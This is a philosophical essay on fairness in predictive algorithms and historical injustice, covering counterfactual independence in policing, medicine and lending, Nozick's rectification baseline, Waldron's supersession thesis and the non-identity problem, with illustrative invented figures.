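A lender that asks how an applicant would have fared with a different race has to decide what else would change with it. Loi and colleagues avoid that decision by keeping race fixed and asking whether the evidence would still hold if an injustice were removed. They call this test counterfactual independence.

Loi and colleagues arrive at the test through two imaginary systems for sending out police patrols. One predicts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras spaced evenly across a city, and when someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the scene. Suppose both systems send patrols mostly to the same minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents then face more stops, searches and shootings. Leaving privacy aside, Loi and colleagues still find the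 camera system less unfair and want to know why.

Error rates don't explain why the predictions seem worse. Even if the police demanded stronger evidence before acting on a prediction, so that both systems raised false alarms equally often, the predictions would still seem worse. Counterfactual fairness doesn't explain it either. If a neighbourhood's racial makeup had been different, its history of investment and crime would probably have been different too, and both systems would have sent fewer patrols.

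### Four steps

Loi and colleagues think the difference lies in why each kind of evidence is informative.

| Step | Historical crime records | Evenly placed cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the mechanism that links the evidence to the outcome | Redlining and segregation led to disinvestment, poor schools and concentrated poverty, which keep crime in the same places | A camera records whoever is in front of it |
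| 2. Decide whether the mechanism is part of a structural injustice | Yes, at several links | No |
| 3. If so, remove the unjust part and see whether the link still holds | Probably not, because crime would be spread more evenly | Nothing to remove |
| 4. Give the result | Fails | Passes |

Some predictions pass this test. Train stations and nightlife districts would attract thieves even in a just society, because people there are crowded together and distracted. A run of break-ins on one block over several nights is also good evidence that the block needs a patrol now. Loi and colleagues expect COMPAS to fail the test, because they think prior arrests, addresses and employment predict reoffending largely through structural disadvantage.

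Evidence that fails the test may be perfectly accurate, and people may still use it, but they should use it differently. Loi and colleagues illustrate this with a scarce drug and an algorithm that estimates who would benefit from it.

Some patients have a genetic variant that stops their bodies from processing the drug properly. This would also be true in a just world, so the evidence passes. Others have type 2 diabetes, which also makes the drug less effective. Poor access to healthy food and preventive care has made diabetes more common in marginalised communities, but the drug would work less well in diabetic patients even in a just world, so this evidence passes too. A third group has low incomes and unstable housing. The drug works normally in their bodies, but they have trouble getting to follow-up appointments or storing the medicine. With equal access, their income and housing would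 no longer predict a poor result, so the evidence fails.

Refusing the drug to diabetic patients or to patients with unstable housing deepens an existing disadvantage. Loi and colleagues find it harder to defend refusing patients with unstable housing, because transport or a case manager could make the drug work as well for them as for anyone else. Nothing a hospital can offer when it allocates the drug would do the same for a diabetic patient.

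This is why failing the test counts against punitive uses and in favour of supportive ones. When evidence is informative only because of an injustice, it tends to identify people the injustice has harmed, and often an obstacle that someone could remove. A city could use the same crime records to decide where to put street lights, and a clinic could offer diabetes prevention in communities where the risk is higher. The two kinds of use are not sharply divided. Loi and colleagues accept that even a police patrol can be supportive if the officers behave like helpful neighbours. They treat refusing someone a drug as punitive even though it merely withholds a benefit, so the fact that refusing a loan also merely withholds a benefit does not show that it isn't punitive.

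### Compounding an injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), Deborah Hellman had already proposed a principle that covers many of these cases. She argues that someone compounds an injustice when they take it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting and thereby make the harm worse. In one of her examples, Amy is more likely than other women to die in the coming year because her partner abuses her, so an insurer that prices accurately will charge her more for life insurance. In another, Aliyah lacks the skills employers want because she went to an unjustly underfunded school. Hellman says that compounding an injustice is a moral reason against an action, but other reasons can outweigh it. In hiring, it may only decide between candidates who are nearly equal.

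Loi and colleagues object that this principle can't distinguish the two policing systems. Segregation and poor schools contributed both to the crime that the cameras record and to the crime in the historical data, and both systems expose innocent residents to more policing. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) contrasts Hellman's principle with Benjamin Eidelson's concern about patterned inequality, which depends on how severe the unequal pattern is, not on whether it began with a wrong. Eidelson's concern would not distinguish the systems either, since both produce the same pattern of patrols.

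Hellman may have a stronger position than Loi and colleagues allow. She describes a direct case, in which injustice explains why the evidence predicts the outcome, and an indirect case, in which injustice explains why the evidence correlates with race or sex. Crime records fit both descriptions. Camera footage fits only the indirect one, because ordinary optics, not injustice, explains why footage indicates crime, though it does so more often in minority neighbourhoods. If the direct case is worse, Hellman can say that the predictive system is worse, and her view then comes close to counterfactual independence. In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, she proposes that American courts ask almost the same question, namely why sex is a good proxy for some trait, and presume its use unlawful if the likely reason is prior injustice.

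The two approaches give different answers in Amy's case. Domestic abuse would be rarer in a more just society, but it would still be dangerous to anyone who suffered it. By the reasoning about diabetes, the insurer's evidence passes, so counterfactual independence provides no objection to charging her more. If the just world contains no abuse at all, then nobody there has a history of abuse, and it's unclear what it would mean for such a history to be informative. Hellman thinks the insurer should not charge Amy more. It could spread the cost over all its customers, perhaps under a law that stops competitors from undercutting it. Her answer seems better to me than raising no objection, but it rests on the wrong done to Amy and not on anything about the evidence.

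*Algorithmic Pluralism* describes a healthcare algorithm that reveals a different gap in the test. The algorithm selected patients for extra care by using their past health costs as a proxy for their future needs. The American system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm underestimated what Black patients needed. Past costs pass the test because they would be better evidence in a just system, where spending would follow need more closely. Yet using them here is plainly unfair. Loi and colleagues can reply that passing the test removes only one objection and leaves others, such as the inaccuracy of the data. But the test alone would not flag evidence made less accurate by injustice. Hellman's principle covers both this kind of evidence and accurate records of the harm that injustice has done.

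### How much would survive without segregation?

Loi and colleagues say that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection doesn't apply to the test, because the test removes an unjust process and never switches anyone's race. They anticipate a broader version of the objection, that segregation has shaped so much of society that nobody can remove it and keep the rest. They reply that this goes too far, since it implies that we can't assess any causal relation independently of injustice. Cameras, drugs and bridges would work the same way in a world without redlining. They also expect some social mechanisms, such as supply and demand, to survive.

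That is enough for the camera case. It helps a lender less, because the lender's evidence depends on several social mechanisms at once, and the modularity objection returns if those mechanisms can't change separately. Past missed payments might predict future ones because some people are careless with bills, which would presumably be true in any society. They might also predict future ones because some families have no savings when they lose a job, possibly because of discrimination. The same borrower can miss a payment for both reasons.

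Switching to other evidence may not help. Hellman imagines Darnell, whose salary is low because employers discriminated against him. His lender knows that income reflects discrimination, so it uses credit history, health and marital status instead. But low pay may have damaged his credit, the stress of discrimination may have damaged his health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry.

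In cases like these, removing the injustice would probably weaken the evidence without making it useless. Suppose that 20% of borrowers from one ZIP code default and 8% from another, and that without segregation the figures would be 13% and 10%. (All four figures are invented.) The ZIP code would still be informative, but the gap would shrink from 12 points to 3. Loi and colleagues' test seems to give conflicting results here, because they say that evidence fails when its predictive value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, but also that it passes if it would remain probative without the injustice. One could report that three-quarters of the gap depends on segregation, but this would require estimating default rates in a world nobody has observed. Loi and colleagues ask only for reasonable confidence about whether a link would hold, which is much easier to have in the camera case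 than in the credit case.

Haslanger (2019), in *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race*, lists causes of racial gaps in educational achievement that include housing segregation, hiring discrimination, the cost of university and the funding of schools from local property taxes. If housing segregation ended but the funding rule stayed, children in poor districts would still attend poorer schools, and an address would still predict grades. Whether that prediction passes the test therefore depends on whether the funding rule counts as an injustice to remove.

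The link between skills and job performance would probably hold under any such list. An employer that turns Aliyah down for lacking skills is therefore using evidence that passes the test, even though she lacks them because of an unjust school. She resembles the diabetic patient, but an employer could train her, whereas a hospital can't make the drug work better in the patient's body. So help may still be useful even when the evidence passes the test, at least where the mechanism is social.

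### A filter on evidence

Loi and colleagues describe their principle as a filter, and it does not provide a label for training a model. In the toy redlining model, race no longer predicts the score once the policy is removed, provided that other family circumstances have the same distribution in both groups, so race fails the test. Neighbourhood resources still add 10 points per unit, so they pass. A lender could use them and give the Black borrower her actual 650, and the test would not provide the 680 she would have had without the policy.

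A designer could use the test to choose a model's inputs, but the model would still learn to predict what borrowers did in the actual world. No single cleaned dataset would suit every model, either. The column for unstable housing should perhaps stay out of a model that rations a drug, but a model that decides who gets a case manager needs it. The modest aim does have the advantage that, to apply the filter, a designer needs to know only whether a link between two facts would hold, not what any particular person's life would have been like.

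### Groups that hierarchy creates

Removing an injustice may also change people's race or gender, depending on how these are defined. In everyday speech, people would keep their race if racism ended. *Gender and Race* (Haslanger, 2000) instead defines a group as racialized if people take its members' bodily features as evidence of ancestry in some region and treat those features as marking the members out for a social position that is in fact subordinate or privileged. This treatment must also help keep the members in that position. Haslanger defines men and women in the same way, except that the features are linked to reproduction, and men are privileged and women subordinate. Both definitions include hierarchy, so a world without it would have no races, and it would have females but no women. She hopes for "a day when there are no more women" in this sense.

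This makes it hard to measure fairness in a corrected world. If nobody there is Black or White in Haslanger's sense, a lender checking for demographic parity has no Black and White approval rates to compare.

How serious this problem is depends on how much injustice the modeller removes. Haslanger's definition requires only that a group be subordinated or privileged in at least one respect, which might be economic, political, legal or social. A world without redlining but with discrimination by employers therefore still has races, and a lender there can still compare its approval rates across them. The groups disappear only when nearly all the injustice has been removed, which is also when one would most like to check that the correction worked.

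Haslanger designed her definitions to help people identify and fight oppression. She allows that other purposes may call for other definitions, and she offers to give up the words "race" and "gender" if someone else is determined to have them. A modeller could therefore define the groups by descent or culture, without reference to hierarchy.

Hardimon (2022), in *Why Social Constructionists Should Embrace Minimalist Race*, defines a minimalist race as a group with a distinctive pattern of visible features, a common ancestry and an origin in a particular part of the world. His list includes sub-Saharan Africans, East Asians and Western Eurasians. He doesn't rank these groups or attribute any shared character or intelligence to them, so his view differs from the outdated biology that Kasirzadeh and Smart reject. Races in this sense could easily continue to exist after racism ended.

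But minimalist races may not be the groups a lender needs. Hispanic Americans can have African, Asian, European or Indigenous ancestry, so they don't form one minimalist race, yet a lender can discriminate against them. And once the hierarchy is gone, it's not obvious why approval rates should be equal between groups that differ only in ancestry and appearance. One might compare the rates to check that no hierarchy remains, but the reason to care about that comparison comes from the hierarchy in our world.

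Biology provides a stronger reason in the case of sex. Haslanger argues in *Future Genders?* that any just society would have to take some account of who bears children, because reproduction places unequal burdens on different bodies. Males and females would therefore remain groups that a society might treat fairly or unfairly. She finds no similar reason for a just society to classify people by skin colour or eye shape. Even the risk of sickle-cell disease doesn't provide one, because some Greeks, Turks and Sicilians also carry the gene, and treatment depends on whether a patient has it.

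Others think that races could continue as cultural groups. In *Cultural Constructionism*, Jeffers argues that political accounts like Haslanger's miss the significance of the cultural side of race. On a cultural account, hierarchy helped to create the races but isn't part of what defines them, so they could continue as equals. Jeffers recounts in *The London Lectures 21-22* that W. E. B. Du Bois was already urging African Americans in 1897 to preserve their distinctiveness so that they could make their own contribution to civilization. Haslanger replies that a cultural account leaves some people out. A child adopted from abroad by White American parents may share nothing of the culture of her birthplace, but other people will still assign her a race and treat her accordingly.

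The cultural reply also works better for the future than for a corrected past. A culture developed under oppression can survive the end of that oppression, but it might never have formed if the oppression had never begun. Haslanger observes that many cultural traditions of different races come partly from living within a racial hierarchy. She also quotes an account on which enslaved Africans arrived in America as many different peoples and slavery made them into one race. A history without slavery might contain Hausa and Fula people but no African Americans, whether one defines that group by its culture or by its position.

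A modeller can avoid some of this by taking the groups from the actual world and asking what the people who are Black here would have had without the injustice. This comparison doesn't depend on whether the corrected world has races or how it would classify these people. But it does require the same people to exist in both worlds, which is much easier to suppose if the injustice is a loan refused last year than if it is the slave trade.

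## Can Nozick's rectification baseline be worked out?

Unlike Loi and colleagues' test, a claim to restoration specifies what someone has lost, so it needs a baseline, the state of affairs against which the loss is measured. The best-known proposal for a baseline comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, and most of the objections to it apply to corrected worlds in general.

### Nozick's principle

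In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) holds that whether a distribution of property is just depends on how it came about. People are entitled only to what they justly acquired when nobody owned it and what they justly received from someone who was entitled to it. He contrasts this with patterned principles, which require people's shares to match some feature such as merit or natural endowment. On his view, we can't tell from the distribution of wealth alone whether the state should do anything about inequality.

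Much actual property was acquired in ways this theory does not allow, so Nozick adds a principle of rectification with roughly four steps.

1. Gather historical information about the earlier situation, the injustice and what actually followed from it.
2. Estimate what would have happened without the injustice. This can be a single best estimate or a probability distribution over what might have happened, using the expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities).
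3. From this, derive one or more descriptions of who would hold what.
4. If actual holdings match none of these descriptions, make one of them real.

Step 3 can yield several admissible descriptions. Nozick suggests in a footnote that the concerns about equality he otherwise rejects might help choose among them.

Nozick does not claim to have worked any of this out, and says he knows of no thorough treatment of the subject. He leaves open whether to compare victims' position with what it would have been without the injustice, or with what it would have been if someone had compensated them promptly. He also leaves open questions about descendants and how far back to go.

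Near the end of the same chapter, Nozick offers a shortcut for societies that lack much historical information. If victims of injustice generally do worse than they otherwise would, and people in the worst-off group are the most likely to be victims of the most serious injustices or descendants of victims, then a rough rule might be to organise society so that the worst-off group does as well as possible. This is close to John Rawls's principle, which Nozick has spent much of the chapter attacking. He admits that the rule may be implausible, but he thinks each society should ask which workable rule comes closest to detailed rectification, given its own history. Until someone has answered that question for a society, he says, his theory can be used to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments there only if rectification clearly could not justify it.

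The shortcut avoids estimating what any particular family would have had, but it benefits poor people whose ancestors suffered no injustice and misses victims' descendants who have done well.

### Waldron's objections

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the standard case against Nozick's second step in a 1992 article, *Superseding Historic Injustice*. (His better-known thesis, that changed circumstances can end an injustice, is a separate argument about wrongs that people say are still going on, as Waldron (2004) explains in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*.)

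Waldron first argues that what a tribe would now own if settlers had not taken its land depends on what its members would have chosen to do with the land, and they never had the chance to decide. Føllesdal, in *Indigenous Minorities and the Shadow of Injustice Past*, quotes Waldron's reply to anyone who hopes to predict that decision. We predict people's choices all the time, but what has authority over property is "the act of choosing", and a prediction isn't one. Pomona College's *Who Owes What?* (2021), a set of course notes on this debate, gives an everyday example. Even if I would have paid you to sing me to sleep had I known how soothing your voice was, I don't owe you anything.

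This is awkward for Nozick in particular, because he remarks that a thief doesn't gain title to stolen goods just because his victims could have given them to him. Justice in holdings, he says, depends on what actually happened. It is unclear why hypothetical sales and investments should create a title if hypothetical gifts can't.

Nozick can reasonably reply that the theft did happen and created a debt, so the counterfactual is needed only to measure that debt. Courts use counterfactuals this way when they award someone lost earnings. This reply shows that using a counterfactual is consistent with his theory, but it doesn't help anyone work out the amount when nearly everything in the counterfactual depends on people's choices.

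One could assume that the owners would have chosen rationally. Waldron accepts that this gives a minimum, since if every transaction had been voluntary, each owner should have ended up at least as well off as he began. Above that minimum, the assumption means treating the actual owners as prudent investors. Waldron imagines a man who loses his own land in a reckless bet and accepts the result. That man might wonder why reparations should protect others from the same sort of misfortune, when some of them would surely have gambled too.

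A third difficulty is that one wrong also affects the holdings of people who were not involved. If a tribe had kept its valley, the farms beside it would have sold for different prices and the railway might have gone elsewhere. People who never met a settler or a member of the tribe would now be richer or poorer. Since Nozick's principle describes holdings in the whole society, it has to correct theirs too. Similarly, removing the policy in the toy redlining model lowers the White borrower's score, though he did nothing wrong.

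Waldron also asks why we should stop at the world without this wrong. If we are prepared to rearrange everyone's property to match a world that never existed, we could pick a better one. Nozick can reply that only an injustice permits the state to rearrange holdings, so the correction should go no further than the injustice did. People who reject his theory can't use that reply. A lender that trains a model on outcomes nobody has observed needs its own reason for choosing the world without redlining over, for example, one in which no child grows up poor.

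### A thousand dollars in stolen wages

A hypothetical case shows how much the choices matter. In 1926 a landowner withholds $1,000 in wages from a farm worker. All dollar amounts and growth rates below are adjusted for inflation.

| What the worker would have done with the money | Value after 100 years |
|---|---|
| Saved it at 2% a year | $7,200 |
| Saved it at 3% a year | $19,200 |
| Saved it at 5% a year | $131,500 |
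| Spent it on rent and food | $0 |
| Bet it and lost | $0 |
| Bet it, won $15,000 and saved that at 3% | $288,300 |

The rate of return alone changes the claim by a factor of 18. The zeros are also too simple, because a year's rent might have kept the worker's daughter in school and raised her wages for life.

Nozick's expected value turns the table into one number. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the worker would have saved the money at 3%, a 65% chance that he would have spent it, and a 5% chance that he would have placed the bet, which wins one time in twenty. The expected value is

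0.30 × $19,200 + 0.65 × $0 + 0.05 × 0.05 × $288,300 ≈ $6,500

Doubling the chance that he saved the money, and lowering the chance that he spent it by the same amount, raises the result to about $12,200. But his heirs would also have had to leave the money alone. If he, his daughter and his grandson each had a 30% chance of doing so, the chance that all three did is 2.7%, and the expected value of the savings falls to about $520.

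An expected value makes sense as a payment, but much less sense as a description of a world. If someone steals a lottery ticket before the draw and destroys it, the victim has lost what the ticket was worth, whether or not it would have won. But if a landowner robbed a thousand such workers, a dataset built from expected values would show each family holding $6,500. In any history that might have happened, some families would have had $19,200 or more and most would have had nothing. The corrected data would show a far more equal society than the one they are supposed to represent.

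What the worker did after the theft may matter too. Suppose he took a second job and recovered most of his loss, while another man in his position gave up. It would be odd to compensate the first man less because he made the effort, and perhaps unfair to charge the landowner for all the losses the second man could have recovered. In *Compensation for Historic Injustice*, Miller (2024) therefore asks whether the calculation needs another counterfactual world besides the one without the wrong.

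Some philosophers doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened without an injustice. Waldron thinks there is no fact about what people would have freely chosen, so better historical records wouldn't help. On a common view of harm, an event harms you to the extent that you would have been better off without it. Peet and Pitcovski (2022) argue in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* that this view faces a related problem if physical processes are a matter of chance, as our best theories suggest.

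### Smaller counterfactuals

Courts deal with the same uncertainty every day in ordinary cases. In *Uncertain Justice*, Winter (2006) imagines that someone breaks a woman's car window just before she leaves for the airport, so she has to take a taxi. The car might have broken down anyway, or lightning might have struck it, but nobody would deny her compensation for the taxi on those grounds.

Winter finds three limits in such cases and applies them to historical claims. Wrongdoers are liable only for losses they could reasonably have foreseen. If the woman had been rushing her sick son to hospital, the vandal would not owe compensation for the boy getting sicker. Wrongdoers are also not liable for losses that are someone else's responsibility, so the vandal stops owing her taxi fares once she has had time to repair the car. Finally, the imagined world must be credible, with people behaving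 normally and nothing bizarre happening.

These limits rule out most of the endless possibilities that worry Waldron, but only by giving up on the larger question. Winter asks whether a particular loss falls within someone's liability, and explicitly does not ask how the world would be today if slavery had never occurred. This is a good way to settle a claim, but it doesn't produce a corrected dataset, which needs a value in every cell. Foreseeability may also exclude the losses that matter most here. An official who coloured a map red in 1937 could have foreseen that families would fail to get mortgages, but probably not that their great-grandchildren would miss payments on their phone bills.

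Other minimal counterfactuals rely on things that tend to stay as they are. The philosopher George Sher, whom Føllesdal quotes, points out that some entitlements persist without anyone doing anything. If a family would have gone on owning its land, we don't need to invent any decisions to conclude that it would own the land now. This reasoning works better for a tribe's territory than for wages, which somebody has to spend or invest.

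Winter's most promising idea is to start the counterfactual later. Some harms consist of falling below a standard, whatever the victim had before. Suppose a seller writes "functional" on the box of a broken bicycle and a customer buys it sixty years later. The customer's loss begins when she buys it, so nobody has to imagine sixty years of alternative history. In the same way, if a past policy leaves a child today without a decent school, we can compare her school with a decent one and ignore what would have happened in 1940. Someone still has to decide what counts as decent and show that the policy caused the shortfall. The remedy would then depend mostly on the chosen standard, whereas Nozick wanted it to depend on history.

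### Which wrongs, and from what date

Choosing which wrongs to remove, and from what date, is even harder for property claims than for redlining, because correcting one injustice can eliminate the basis for another claim.

Suppose the landowner's grandfather had seized the farm from a Native family in 1850. Then no single corrected history gives both the worker and the Native family what they claim. Removing only the wage theft gives the worker his $1,000, but it leaves the farm with the landowner and treats his title as good. Removing the seizure leaves the farm with the Native family, but then the worker may never have come to the county or earned any wages there, so he might have no wage claim even though he was plainly robbed.

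Going back to the first injustice is hardly practical. Byas, in *Rectification and Historic Injustice*, writes that the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer found so much force and fraud behind existing land titles that he gave up on private ownership of land. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard instead presumed titles legitimate until someone produced evidence against them. If the evidence shows a theft, the rightful owner gets the property back. If no rightful owner can be found, an innocent holder keeps it, and a complicit one loses it to whoever claims it first. Applying Rothbard's rule requires knowing only what actually happened. But the rule covers only things that still exist and have an owner, so it does little for someone whose grandparents never received a mortgage.

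The baseline also has trouble with wrongs that someone else would have committed. Suppose E pushes someone in front of a truck, and F would have done so if E hadn't. In the nearest world without E's push, the victim is just as badly injured, so E seems to have made no difference. Winter answers that the imagined world should be morally rectified, so it must leave out F's push too, and E still owes the victim compensation.

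This matters for redlining, where several institutions excluded the same families. If the Federal Housing Administration had agreed to insure a Black family's mortgage in 1938, a private lender might still have refused the loan. In that case, a strict causal estimate of the agency's effect on the family is zero, but under Winter's rule the family gets a house. His answer seems right about what the agency owes, since a wrongdoer shouldn't benefit because others also did wrong. But the resulting world differs from ours by more than one agency's policy, and the natural experiments that economists use to estimate a single policy's effect don't measure that larger difference. A modeller who follows Winter also has to decide which later events were wrongs, and so needs much of the list of injustices that choosing a single one was meant to avoid.

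### People who exist because of the wrong

The people whose lives we are trying to correct might not have existed had the injustice not occurred. Derek Parfit made this difficulty, the non-identity problem, famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A policy that changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children therefore changes who is born.

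Christopher Morris applied this to rectification in the same year. Suppose the farm worker had a three-year-old daughter when the landowner cheated him, and a son was born two years later. The daughter can say that she would have had a better childhood if her father had received his wages. The son can't say this, because with $1,000 more the family would probably have lived differently in countless small ways, and he would never have been conceived. It seems strange that two children who grew up hungry in the same house should have such different claims. The son's problem also applies to every later descendant.

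As Byas explains, the problem prevents us from saying that slavery made the descendants of enslaved people either better or worse off, because they have no alternative condition to compare with their actual one. It therefore doesn't imply that they should be grateful for slavery.

Winterbottom (2012), in *Corrective Justice, Harm, and Reparations for Historical Injustice*, defends a counterfactual account of harm as a basis for reparations to people alive today. According to Byas, most philosophers who argue for reparations avoid relying on it directly.

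The claim could instead belong to a group. A nation can exist both in the actual world and in the world without the injustice, even if its present members exist only in the actual one. The political philosopher Kok-Chor Tan makes this kind of argument for former colonies, after conceding that counterfactuals are "too indeterminate" to support individuals' claims. The reviewer of *Reparations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews regrets that Tan conceded so much to Waldron. *Legacies of Historical Injustice* (2024), the introduction to a journal's special issue, reports that David Heyd, by contrast, argues that appealing to groups does not avoid the non-identity problem at all.

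The appeal to groups is most convincing for a tribe that signed a treaty and still has a government, and least convincing where the injustice helped to create the group, as slavery did with African Americans. But even a tribe's claim doesn't determine what any one member should receive, and a lender has to score members one at a time.

### A new wrong in each generation

Bernard Boxill, George Sher and Andrew I. Cohen have each defended an argument that doesn't require anyone to exist in a world without the original injustice. Formerly enslaved people were owed compensation, which was still unpaid when they had children. Those children grew up with less than they would have had if someone had paid it after they were born. The actual history and the one with payment divide only after the children's birth, so the same children exist in both. The failure to pay is a new wrong to the children,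 who are then owed compensation too. Failing to pay them wrongs the next generation in the same way, and so on to the present.

The worker's son now has a claim. When the son was born in 1928, the landowner still owed the worker $1,000 and could have paid it at any time.

Cohen discusses what he calls the voluntarist objection, that paying the father might not have helped the son, because the father could have spent the money on himself or given it to a friend. This is Waldron's point about unmade choices, applied to each generation in turn. Cohen answers that parents have a duty to provide for their children, so children have a right to part of what their parents own. Anyone who withholds the father's money is therefore withholding something that already belongs partly to the child. The child's claim then no longer depends on guessing what the father would have done.

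Some libertarians deny that the law may enforce such a duty. Byas thinks this is hard to accept, because it would leave parents legally free to let their children starve. A more moderate critic might say that parents owe their children only survival, which every living claimant has had. Cohen replies that parents who raised a child in a cage, with just enough food to survive, would meet that standard. He thinks the duty includes providing at least some of the material conditions a child needs to develop a range of abilities.

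That gives the argument a threshold, and Byas shows that the threshold can break the chain. John and Jane both descend from enslaved people and are equally poor. John's family has always been poor, but Jane's grandfather became a successful lawyer and provided well for her father, who later fell into poverty. Nobody deprived Jane's father as a child, so he has no claim of this kind, and neither does she. It's hard to believe that one prosperous grandfather should make this difference.

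Cohen suggests combining the argument with a simpler one about inheritance. The landowner owed the worker money, and when the worker died, his heirs inherited the claim to it, as they would any other sum owed to him. Stephen Kershnar objects that the family would almost certainly have spent some of the money. Defenders reply that this is irrelevant because the worker never received the money and so never spent it, and his heirs inherited the claim. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that such claims can be inherited, because restitution is supposed to make the victim whole and the victim is dead. Byas points to wrongful death lawsuits, in which relatives collect for a wrong done to someone else.

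Inheritance also limits the total. At 3% interest, the landowner's debt has grown to $19,200, and eight living heirs would get $2,400 each. The amount no longer depends on whether the worker was a saver or a gambler. Interest is still a little counterfactual, since it represents what the money could have earned, and without it each heir would get $125. This is probably the most workable version of Nozick's baseline, but it yields only a sum of money, and we can't work out from it where the heirs would have grown up, what they would have wanted or whether they would have repaid a loan.

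David Boonin tries to cover those wider effects. He argues that the American state took part in slavery, still exists, and left behind social conditions that still harm Black Americans, much as toxic waste harms people who move in years after the spill. We can identify people as victims of pollution without comparing their lives to a world that never had it. Byas objects that this argument may prove too much, because Boonin accepts that slavery has plausibly made all Americans worse off in the long run. By his reasoning, the state would also owe reparations to White Americans with no enslaved ancestors.

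### The same person in both worlds

Causal models of individuals avoid the non-identity problem by assuming that the same people exist in the actual and altered worlds. They hold each person's background factors, U, fixed across the two, so each row in the actual data matches exactly one row, for the same person, in the corrected data.

For a recent event this is usually harmless. If an employer rejected an applicant last year, she exists whether or not he was prejudiced. But suppose the policy in the toy redlining model began in 1935 and the Black borrower was born in 1990. Without the policy, she almost certainly wouldn't have been born. The model still gives her a score of 680 in that world, because nothing in its equations determines who is born. Fawkes and colleagues worried about people who would never have applied to law school, but in this case some people in the data would never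 have lived, and others who aren't in the data would have lived instead. Treating the mother's race as a protected attribute along with the applicant's, as Kusner and colleagues recommend, makes the problem worse, because a woman who had lived as a member of another race would probably have had different children.

One can reinterpret the 680 as the score of someone similar to the borrower. Byas uses this idea when he says that, strictly speaking, White Americans may be worse off than their "closest counterparts" in a world without slavery. The borrower's counterpart would be whoever has U = 8 in that world. But U describes her family's circumstances, so the modeller would have to identify that family in a world where her grandparents might have married other people.

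The borrower might never have been born in a world without redlining. That doesn't prevent anyone from estimating the average score in that world or training a model on the number 680. But it matters when the lender explains the number to her. "You would have had 680" is not true if she would never have been born. It may be true that someone in a similar position would have had 680, but that doesn't show that she has lost 30 points, so the lender needs a different reason for giving them to her.

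A modeller could take an idea from Boxill, Sher and Cohen and start the correction after the borrower's birth. Suppose the city had compensated her family when she was six, and the family had used the money to move somewhere with 8 units of resources instead of 5. If N is the average over her first 18 years, it rises to 7 and her score rises by 20 points to 670. She exists in both histories, so those 20 points are a loss she herself suffered. A payment at her birth would have given her the full 680, so the modeller has to decide when the city should have paid. In either case, unless the money came from his family, her White neighbour keeps his 700 because the policy still happened.

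## Can changed circumstances override the old baseline?

Suppose historians could find out exactly what every family would own if some past theft had never happened. Waldron's doubts about choices that nobody made would no longer matter, and Nozick's second step would be easy. Waldron's supersession thesis would still be a problem. According to this thesis, a situation that was unjust when it arose can become just when circumstances change, so going back to the old holdings could be wrong.

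### The waterholes

Waldron argues from a simple model in which groups, including the Fs and the Gs, live on a dry plain. In a version with invented numbers, there are 40 Fs and 60 Gs, each person needs 10 litres of water a day to survive, and the Gs' waterhole yields 1,200 litres a day.

1. At first there are enough waterholes for everyone. Each group has its own, and the Gs can fairly tell the Fs to go and use theirs.
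2. Out of greed, the Fs force the Gs to share and take 600 litres a day, while keeping their own waterhole to themselves. This is unjust, and they ought to leave.
3. A drought dries up every waterhole in the east except the Gs'. The Fs now need 400 litres a day from it to survive.
4. If the Fs had never invaded, the Gs would now have to let them in. So the Fs' use of the waterhole, which was unjust the day before the drought, has become part of what justice requires.

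In this version, a corrected world can still give the right answer. If we remove the invasion and keep the drought, the Gs share their water, provided they behave well. But the distribution just before the invasion, when the Gs had all 1,200 litres, no longer works as a guide.

Waldron then adds a complication that is a bigger problem for corrected worlds. If the Fs had stayed at home, they might have been able to walk to another waterhole in the west when their own dried up, but the invasion has taken them too far away to reach it. In the world without the invasion, the Fs live in the west, the Gs drink alone and nobody has wronged anyone. A system that copied that distribution in the actual world would send the Fs on a march that many would not survive, even with complete and accurate knowledge of what would have happened without the invasion.

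Waldron asks us to think about the Fs' infant children, who did nothing wrong even if their parents are to blame for their situation. The children are at the Gs' waterhole only because of the invasion. He concludes that an injustice can itself create the circumstances that later make its result no longer unjust.

### From the plain to New Zealand

The model shows that supersession is possible, but not that any actual claim has been superseded. Denying the possibility would mean holding that changed circumstances never affect what people are entitled to, which is hard to believe. Waldron stresses that the passage of time alone doesn't supersede a claim, and that later changes can also make an injustice worse.

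Waldron's main real-world example is New Zealand, where the British Crown acquired 34 million acres from the Māori tribe Ngāi Tahu for just over £14,750 and left the tribe 35,000 acres. He accepts that such dealings were unjust, but the population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, and the settlers' descendants have no other country they could all go to. He contrasts this with Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, which he also considers unjust. The settlers there live within a day's walk of a state that would take them back, so he thinks they can't defend staying on the grounds that they have nowhere else to go.

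Patton argues in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron establishes the possibility of supersession only for limited circumstances, and that it is unclear whether the colonisation of Australia meets them. Even in New Zealand, extending the argument from water to land is a large step. People need somewhere to live and a way to earn a living, but this doesn't show that they need every right their present titles give them.

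Reibold (2019), in *Why indigenous land rights have not been superseded*, therefore divides property in land into rights to benefit from it, control it, use it and access it. Present holders keep the rights they need for basic distributive justice or because of their attachment to the land, and the other rights return to the Indigenous owners. For example, a family might go on farming its land while the tribe regained access to a burial site and a say in any sale.

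Waldron thinks attachment can also lead to supersession, because people who lost land long ago must have found another way to live, while the present occupants have built their lives around it. This argument seems less convincing for sacred places. *Against Supersession* (2011), by the legal scholar Douglas Sanderson, quotes Waldron's concession that lost lands may be just as central to a people's way of life a hundred years later.

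### How much, and for how long

The philosophers Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore distinguish full from partial supersession. If supersession is full, the Fs and Gs might share the water equally at 12 litres each, giving the Gs 720 litres and the Fs 480. If it is partial, the old injustice still affects how they divide the water, and the Fs might get only the 400 litres they need, leaving 800 for the Gs.

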